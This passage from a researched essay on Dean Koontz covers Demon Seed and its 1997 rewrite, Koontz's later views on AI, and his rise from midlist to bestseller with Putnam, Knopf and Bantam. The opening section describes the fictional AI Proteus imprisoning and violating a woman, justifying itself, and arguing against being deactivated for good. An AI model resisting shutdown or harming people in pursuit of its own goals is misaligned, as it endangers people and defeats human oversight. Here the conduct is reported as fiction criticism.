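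By the end the child is growing in an incubator in the basement, ready to receive Proteus's mind. Susan pretends to have accepted her role, and when Proteus relaxes she pulls out the plugs, which also puts out the lights. She has memorised where the instruments are, so she finds one in the dark and attacks Shenk with it, and he knocks over the incubator as he falls. TV Tropes reports that she kills the child too. The text stops while Proteus, shut in its box again, is explaining why nobody would be so unreasonable as to deactivate it for good.

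According to Collecting Koontz's entry on the revised edition, enough readers mistook this for a printing error that booksellers received a letter on Koontz's letterhead assuring them that no text was missing.

Koontz says that the first version had no humour, and that the joke in the second is a vastly intelligent machine with no common sense. Reviewers disagree about whether the comedy works. Sherman, who generally hates villains as narrators, finds the machine's voice "pitch-perfect", funny and obviously monstrous. The Bedlam Files finds it dreary and prefers the 1973 book, despite its flaws, for its strangeness. Asked about a graphic novel in 2010, Koontz replied in *Have you thought about having Demon Seed revisited as a graphic novel* that it would have to follow the rewrite, which was "immeasurably better".

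The rewrite has stayed on sale much longer than the original did. The Berkley paperback went through at least 21 printings, and the 21st was the first to include a new afterword. Koontz has also written a sequel, "Friend of Man and Woman", a short story that was published with the novel in 2022, as Collecting Koontz's *Friend of Man and Woman* records. In it, someone switches Proteus back on and regrets it. Koontz wrote in 2010 that producers asked him about a new film every year or so, but that MGM owned the rights and would not sell them.

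### Was it a warning?

The best evidence that Koontz meant the 1973 novel as a warning comes from its ending. The Bedlam Files quotes a passage saying that people, busy with their petty differences of race and philosophy, had ignored "the much larger threat which had grown behind them. The machine." A reader on Goodreads' *Demon Seed* page quotes the same passage in Spanish, so it does come from the book.

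Before that closing line, the story is about Proteus threatening one woman in one house, and most of the horror lies in what it does to her body. That is why The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups the novel with Koontz's stories of monstrous children. Malevolent computers were also a popular subject in the early 1970s, as The Bedlam Files points out, and it was easy to end a story about one with a line about the machine. The fanzine column, which Koontz may have written, calls the book experimental and does not mention a message.

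Koontz later remarked that the book was more a clever idea than a novel. He was judging how well he had written it, and a clever idea can still be a warning.

The 2010 essay is stronger evidence about what Koontz came to think. He describes the computer as "the ultimate intellectual", obsessed with one big idea and willing to reach utopia at any cost, and compares it with Marx, Freud, Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He writes that the computer, though fearsome, "couldn't kill a tiny fraction as many people" as a human being with a utopian movement. This nearly reverses the 1973 ending, in which people's quarrels over philosophy kept them from seeing the real danger, because Koontz now saw the philosophies themselves as the danger. Throughout the essay he also calls the computer Prometheus, which in the novel is the name of the project that built it.

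One passage in the rewrite comes closer to a warning for engineers than anything reviewers quote from the 1973 version. Hachette uses it to advertise the book on its *Demon Seed* page. The machine reminds its maker that he expected it might become conscious, but says he hardly considered that it would then develop needs and emotions, which it calls inevitable. Readers have reason to distrust the machine because it is making excuses for kidnapping and rape, but nothing in the plot proves it wrong on this point.

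In 1973 Koontz probably set out to frighten readers with a new idea and added the moral at the end. No statement from the time shows that he had a larger purpose.

### What Koontz has said since

Koontz has talked about intelligent machines only occasionally, usually while discussing something else. In September 2022 he was a guest on Humanize, a podcast from the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Humanize's *Dean Koontz on His Vocation as an Author* lists "the problem with transhumanism" among the subjects. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In Mind Matters' report on the conversation, *Human Exceptionalism is a Central Theme for Novelist Dean Koontz*, he predicts that the values of the resulting civilization would be "more machine-like than they would be human", and he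 calls that civilization cold, heartless and self-involved. He objects to what people would become, and he could do so without fearing computers.

The next year he built a thriller on the idea. In *After Death* (2023), Michael Mace dies in an accident at a biohazard laboratory and comes back able to enter and control anything connected to the internet. This is his only advantage, and he can still be shot dead. He uses it to protect a woman and her son, and the villain hunting him is an ordinary human, a federal agent. Koontz told Romo (2023), in *Good and Evil, Golden Retrievers, and a Matter of Perspective*, that he doubted the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who expects humans to merge with machines and so achieve a kind of immortality. Koontz called the claim that people would become a thousand times more intelligent "a fantasy".

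Koontz speaks most directly about artificial intelligence in the same interview. He expects it to be as alien as a creature from another world, so nobody can foresee how it will reason, and he thinks it could be as terrible as it could be advantageous. His main worry is religious. Because AI is "not a creature with a soul", he believes good and evil will mean nothing to it, and it may decide for itself which is which.

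Proteus only partly fits this description. Its lust, jealousy and self-pity are human traits, and much of the comedy in the 1997 version depends on them. But it decides for itself what is good, and it never doubts that it is right.

Koontz also discussed AI on The Literary Life, a podcast by the bookseller Mitchell Kaplan. In the extract in Literary Hub's *Dean Koontz on Staying Engaged and Staying Off The Internet*, he says he keeps up with new technology by reading newspapers and magazines and having an assistant look things up for him. He has stayed offline from the beginning because he knows he is obsessive and was afraid he would not be able to stop.

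## Sales figures and publishers' accounts: Whispers, Watchers and after

The film of *Demon Seed* made Koontz better known as a science fiction writer in 1977, two years after he had stopped writing science fiction. He estimates that the label stuck for another six to eight years, so it probably outlasted *Whispers* (1980), the novel that Publishers Weekly credits with removing it. In February 1990, a magazine for book collectors still titled an article "Dean R. Koontz: Horror & Science Fiction Writer". Michael Sauers lists the article in The Collector's Guide to Dean Koontz's *Notable Articles About, Appearances, Interviews, Parodies, and References*.

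In the 1970s Koontz sold suspense novels to Random House and Atheneum. These novels made him a midlist author, one whose books publishers expect to sell steadily but not to become bestsellers.

Phyllis Grann did more than any other editor to change this. In 1976, as editor-in-chief of the paperback house Pocket Books, she bought *The Key to Midnight*, Koontz's first novel as Leigh Nichols. The next year she took the same post at Putnam and bought *The Vision*, which came out under his own name. It was the first of twelve novels he published with her there.

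Koontz was also developing what he calls the "genre-bridger", a novel that combines several genres. He told Publishers Weekly that he liked many sorts of fiction and saw no reason a suspense novel could not have a science fiction element or a major love story.

### *Whispers*

In *Whispers*, Hilary Thomas, a Los Angeles screenwriter, has recently visited Bruno Frye's vineyard in the Napa Valley. Frye attacks her in her home, and she drives him off at gunpoint. When the police telephone his house that night, he answers, so he cannot have been in Los Angeles. He comes back the next day and she stabs him. A detective, Tony Clemenza, takes her to the morgue to identify the body, and then Frye attacks her again.

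Frye is two men, identical twins whose mother was made pregnant by her own father. They were born with cauls, pieces of membrane, over their faces, and she took them for demons. She called both boys Bruno, brought them up as one person and punished each for what the other did. Frye kills women because he believes that his dead mother has returned in their bodies.

Whispers was supposed to free Koontz from science fiction, and it contains none. Publishers Weekly lists suspense, police procedural, romance and horror among its ingredients. The plot about the twins combines these genres. The police have to deal with a false alibi, the dead man who walks belongs to a horror story, and Hilary and Clemenza fall in love while they look for the explanation.

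Rambo finds the realistic explanations in Koontz's novels a little stretched at times, and complains that characters in *Whispers* stop to make long speeches on anything from politics to the meaning of life. The Collector's Guide to Dean Koontz's *Whispers* quotes an inscription of February 1986 in which Koontz says his editors insisted he cut 350 pages from the book. He says he thought a tenth of their requests deserved serious consideration, and that the editors "were not happy."

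Putnam published the hardcover of *Whispers* in June 1980, at 444 pages and $12.95. Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes Publishers Weekly calling it "an incredible, terrifying tale". The book reached the bestseller lists only as a paperback, which Berkley published in April 1981 at $2.95 and which went through at least 48 printings. Koontz's breakthrough is usually dated to 1980, but if measured by sales, it came in 1981.

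### The first hardcover bestseller

Putnam remained cautious about hardcovers despite Koontz's success in paperback. Koontz says the publisher printed only 5,000 hardcover copies of *Phantoms* (1983), in which an ancient creature like a giant amoeba has emptied a ski town of its people. He had meant to combine horror with science fiction, adventure and mystery. Before publication, most of the people he worked with told him the book was too much of a horror story for the readers who had bought *Whispers*.

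Koontz told Stafford that his publisher had said he would never have a hardcover bestseller, because he did not write that kind of book. He threatened to leave unless she made at least a minimal effort. She did, and his next book reached the bestseller list. Koontz does not name it, but it must be *Strangers*, which Putnam published in April 1986.

In *Strangers*, people thousands of miles apart begin to suffer terrors they cannot explain. A man in California sleepwalks, a young doctor in Massachusetts has panic attacks, and a former Marine who owns a motel in Nevada becomes afraid of the dark. They discover that they have all met before, at the motel. Reviewers found the book far too long. Publishers Weekly wrote that Koontz took "an unconscionable time" over the story, and Kirkus Reviews (1986) called the book padded and its secret too close to a Spielberg film. Kirkus had dismissed *The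 Vision* as drivel nine years earlier, but its critic for *Strangers* saw "a new sense of ambition" and thought the best pages had nothing to do with genre writing.

### *Watchers*

*Watchers*, published in February 1987, relies on science fiction from its first chapters. Two genetically engineered animals have escaped from the secret government laboratory that made them. One is a golden retriever with near-human intelligence. Scientists made the other, the Outsider, from a baboon and gave it larger claws and jaws. The people around it treated it with disgust, and it hates humans, but it hates the dog more.

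Travis Cornell, a former soldier who has lost most of the people he loved, meets the dog while hiking in a canyon. He soon realises that something is stalking them, and he takes the dog home. When he sees how intelligent it is, he names it Einstein. The two later rescue Nora Devon, a recluse brought up by a cruel aunt, from a man who is harassing her.

Each part of the plot follows from the laboratory's work. The Outsider can track Einstein anywhere, so Travis and Nora can never settle, which keeps up the suspense. Federal agents want the animals back. Vince Nasco, a killer hired by Soviet agents to murder the scientists, learns about the dog and decides to catch and sell it. The love story also depends on Einstein, who brings Travis and Nora together when both are too damaged to look for company, and gives them something to protect.

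Koontz had used part of this plot in *Anti-Man* (1970), but the fugitive there is an android in an overpopulated future. *Watchers* is set in contemporary California and has a dog that readers can care about even if they don't like science fiction.

Publishers Weekly described *Watchers* as Lassie crossed with E.T., with touches of *The Wolfen* and *The Godfather*. Its reviewer found the book "thoroughly frightening and entertaining", though the climax was a little weak, and thought it would move Koontz nearer to Stephen King's sales. Penguin Random House misquotes this review on its page for the novel. Its version begins with "His best story yet!", which is not in the review on the magazine's website, and shortens "supernatural thriller" to "thriller" without marking the cut. The page also quotes stronger praise from Kirkus Reviews ("A breakthrough for Koontz") and The New York Times Book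 Review, which preferred him to King for depth and humour.

Not every critic liked *Watchers*. The *Watchers (DRK)* entry in The Collector's Guide to Dean Koontz quotes a September 1987 notice in the magazine *Books* that found it "neither potent nor practiced". The entry also records that David Morrell and Hank Wagner included the novel in *Thrillers: 100 Must Reads* in 2010.

Putnam announced a first printing of 100,000 copies for *Watchers*, twenty times that of *Phantoms* four years earlier. The Literary Guild, a book club, made the novel a main selection. Koontz says more than 20,000 readers later asked him for a sequel. He did not write one, but he put another highly intelligent dog into *Fear Nothing* (1997) partly to satisfy them.

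### Which breakthrough?

Writers on Koontz have called several of these books his breakthrough, and they mean different things by it.

| Date | Book | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | *The Key to Midnight*, *The Funhouse* | Reported paperback sales of over a million each, under pen names |
| April 1981 | *Whispers* | First appearance on the New York Times list, in paperback |
| April 1986 | *Strangers* | First hardcover bestseller |
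| February 1987 | *Watchers* | A breakthrough in the opinion of Kirkus Reviews |
| 1988 | *Lightning* | Number six on the New York Times list |
| 5 February 1989 | *Midnight* | First number one |

The sales figures for Koontz's pen-name books are the least certain. Koontz told Stafford that several of his paperbacks sold a million copies before he had a hardcover bestseller, but he did not name them. By his account, *Demon Seed* sold even more in 1977, thanks to the film. Publishers Weekly and Rambo agree on what *Whispers* and *Strangers* achieved, though neither gives a chart position.

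The later entries are easier to check. The Los Angeles Times article *Slow, Steady Koontz Is Suddenly on Top* (1989) reports that *Midnight* had entered the New York Times list the week before, based on three days of sales. It also reports that *Lightning* had been his highest-placed book until then, so *Watchers* must have peaked below number six. No book by Koontz appears among the New York Times' number-one hardcover novels of 1987 or 1988. *Midnight* held first place for three weeks, until Danielle Steel's *Star* replaced it. It ranked eleventh in fiction for 1989, according to the annual lists at the University of Virginia.

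Koontz remembers the sequence differently. He told Stafford that his first bestseller came in "about '85", and that *Lightning* came before *Watchers*. The date is nearly right if he meant hardcovers, since *Strangers* followed in 1986, but it is four years late for *Whispers*. He was wrong about the order of *Lightning* and *Watchers*, which he gives correctly in his afterword to *Lightning*.

In that afterword, Koontz also says his publisher called *Lightning* unpublishable, though she had liked *Watchers* enough to put aside her usual objections to mixed genres. *Lightning* follows Laura Shane from her birth in 1955, when a stranger stops a drunken doctor from delivering her. The stranger turns out to be a time traveller from 1944 who has fallen in love with her. One of the publisher's objections was that no writer could sustain suspense over thirty years of a character's life.

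### Koontz and Grann

By Koontz's account, success did not change his publisher's mind. He does not name her in his interview with Stafford, but Grann was the publisher at Putnam in these years. She telephoned to say that *Midnight* would be number one, then added, before he could celebrate, that it would never happen again because he did not write that kind of book. He told Stafford that they had five number ones together and that she said the same thing each time. Koontz also tells the story in his afterword to *Midnight*, and he says the novel has sold over seven million copies in 32 languages.

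Grann told Publishers Weekly in 1998 that the same years had been a pleasure. She said that Putnam had taken Koontz from mass-market paperbacks to hardcovers and then to number one in both, and she praised his development of character. She called his departure "sad, really sad" and said she would like to have him back.

Both accounts could be true, since she was not answering his story about the telephone calls, and an editor may be proud of a success she did not expect to last. But Putnam's spending does not suggest she was holding him back by then. For *Midnight*, Publishers Weekly (1989) reported a first printing of 200,000 copies and $150,000 for advertising and promotion, all planned before the book reached number one. Publishers announce such figures to impress booksellers, but they don't usually do so for a writer they plan to neglect. Koontz did no publicity for the book because he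 was busy with his next novel.

In an essay on his website titled *Cold Fire*, Koontz recalls that the novel of that name combined suspense, romance, the supernatural and science fiction, and that, unusually, neither his publisher nor his agent asked him to rewrite it or put it away.

The chronology of his departure also needs correcting. Koontz told Stafford that he decided to look for a publisher who believed in him after the five number ones. *The Bad Place* reached the top in February 1990 and *Dragon Tears* in January 1993. *Cold Fire* and *Hideaway*, which came between them, were presumably also among the five. But newspapers had reported his move to Knopf in August 1992, so if *Dragon Tears* was the fifth, he had decided to leave before it reached number one.

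He tells a similar story about *Odd Thomas* (2003), his novel about a cook who sees the dead. He says a later publisher hated it and would let him write more about the character only if he delivered other novels first. *Odd Thomas* went through 14 or 15 printings, and by his figures the series has sold more than 40 million copies. Koontz likes stories in which readers prove a publisher wrong. He probably did hear the remarks he attributes to Grann, but he may have made them more regular when retelling them.

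He had tried to leave Putnam earlier. *A Storm So Bright and Beautiful* (Koontz, 2026) reprints an old piece about a dinner at which Warner Books tried to win him over. He says he would gladly have gone to Warner, but that his agent, whom he doesn't name, secretly worked to keep him at Putnam, at great expense to him. In 1998 he spoke well of two former agents to Publishers Weekly.

### The horror label

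Koontz said in 1998 that he wanted to leave Putnam because of how it presented his books. "I've written some horror but I don't like horror," he told Publishers Weekly. He felt that the packaging led readers to expect something different from what he had written.

Koontz accepted part of the blame for the horror label. "Some things you do haunt you forever," he said. In 1987 he had agreed to be the first president of the Horror Writers of America, a new professional association. He resigned within two years over its infighting, much of it about awards, but by then many people in publishing thought of him as a horror writer.

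The label was older than the presidency, however, so the presidency could at most have strengthened it. The Collector's Guide to Dean Koontz lists a 1985 article in the horror magazine Fangoria titled "Horror in Print: Dean R. Koontz". Koontz himself describes *Phantoms* as a horror story, among other things, and his colleagues had worried about that in 1983.

Rambo reports that Koontz argues his books are not horror because they are optimistic and do not end as darkly as most novels in the field. In 1998, booksellers still shelved nearly all his novels under horror, where few mainstream critics looked. Bridging genres had freed him from one label, but he acquired another because shops had to put each book on a single shelf. In 2023, the Irish Times still ran a headline about his threats to leave publishers who put the word "horror" on his covers.

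### Knopf and Bantam

In 1992 Koontz turned to Robert Gottlieb, an agent at William Morris who represented Tom Clancy. Gottlieb flew to California and talked with him for two days. Before leaving, he suggested that each of them write down the ideal publisher, and both wrote Knopf. They had a deal in about 48 hours. Press reports put it at $18.9 million for three new novels, in addition to the money for the paperback reissues.

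Koontz was soon unhappy at Knopf too. "I was in the same box," he told Publishers Weekly. When he delivered *Intensity*, a thriller about a young woman who pursues a murderer, Knopf's president, Sonny Mehta, called it "so avant-garde". Koontz counts it among his favourites. By the time he was ready to deliver the third book, he had concluded that nobody there understood what he was doing.

Koontz moved to Bantam in late 1996 for three books, at a reported price of nearly $6 million each for North American and book club rights. Knopf's $18.9 million came to $6.3 million a novel, so the move brought him no obvious increase, though the Knopf figure may have covered different rights. This supports his own explanation that he had a long lunch with Bantam's president, Irwyn Applebaum, and liked him for promising only what was possible. Gottlieb gave a more commercial reason, praising how Bantam's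 parent company, Bertelsmann, managed its business.

Bantam had also published *Demon Seed*. Publishers Weekly reported that Bantam had paid Koontz less for that novel than a thousandth of his new advance, which means less than about $6,000.

Applebaum thought word of mouth had sold Koontz's books for years, "first in paperback, then in hardcover". He said this while promoting a new Koontz novel, but the record supports him. Koontz did not fly, had made no promotional appearances outside California for two decades, and had never been on the main morning television programmes. He took 18 years to get from *Star Quest* to *Strangers*, and nearly three more to reach number one.

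### Koontz in 2026

Koontz, now 81, is still publishing. Amazon has published him since 2019, and he told Stafford that his current publisher, unlike earlier ones, does not resist his changes of genre.

The usual figure for Koontz's sales, 500 million copies, comes from his own website, and his author's note in Stafford repeats it. Publishers Weekly gave a figure of over 200 million in 1998. An interviewer was already using the 500 million figure in January 2023, so nobody has updated this round number for some years, and no independent audit supports it. His number-one positions are better documented, because newspapers printed them at the time.

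Koontz's next novel is *A Storm So Bright and Beautiful*. It seems to be coming out in hardcover and trade paperback at the same time, which would be a first for him, according to Sauers (2026, *What's New and Updated, November 29, 2026*).
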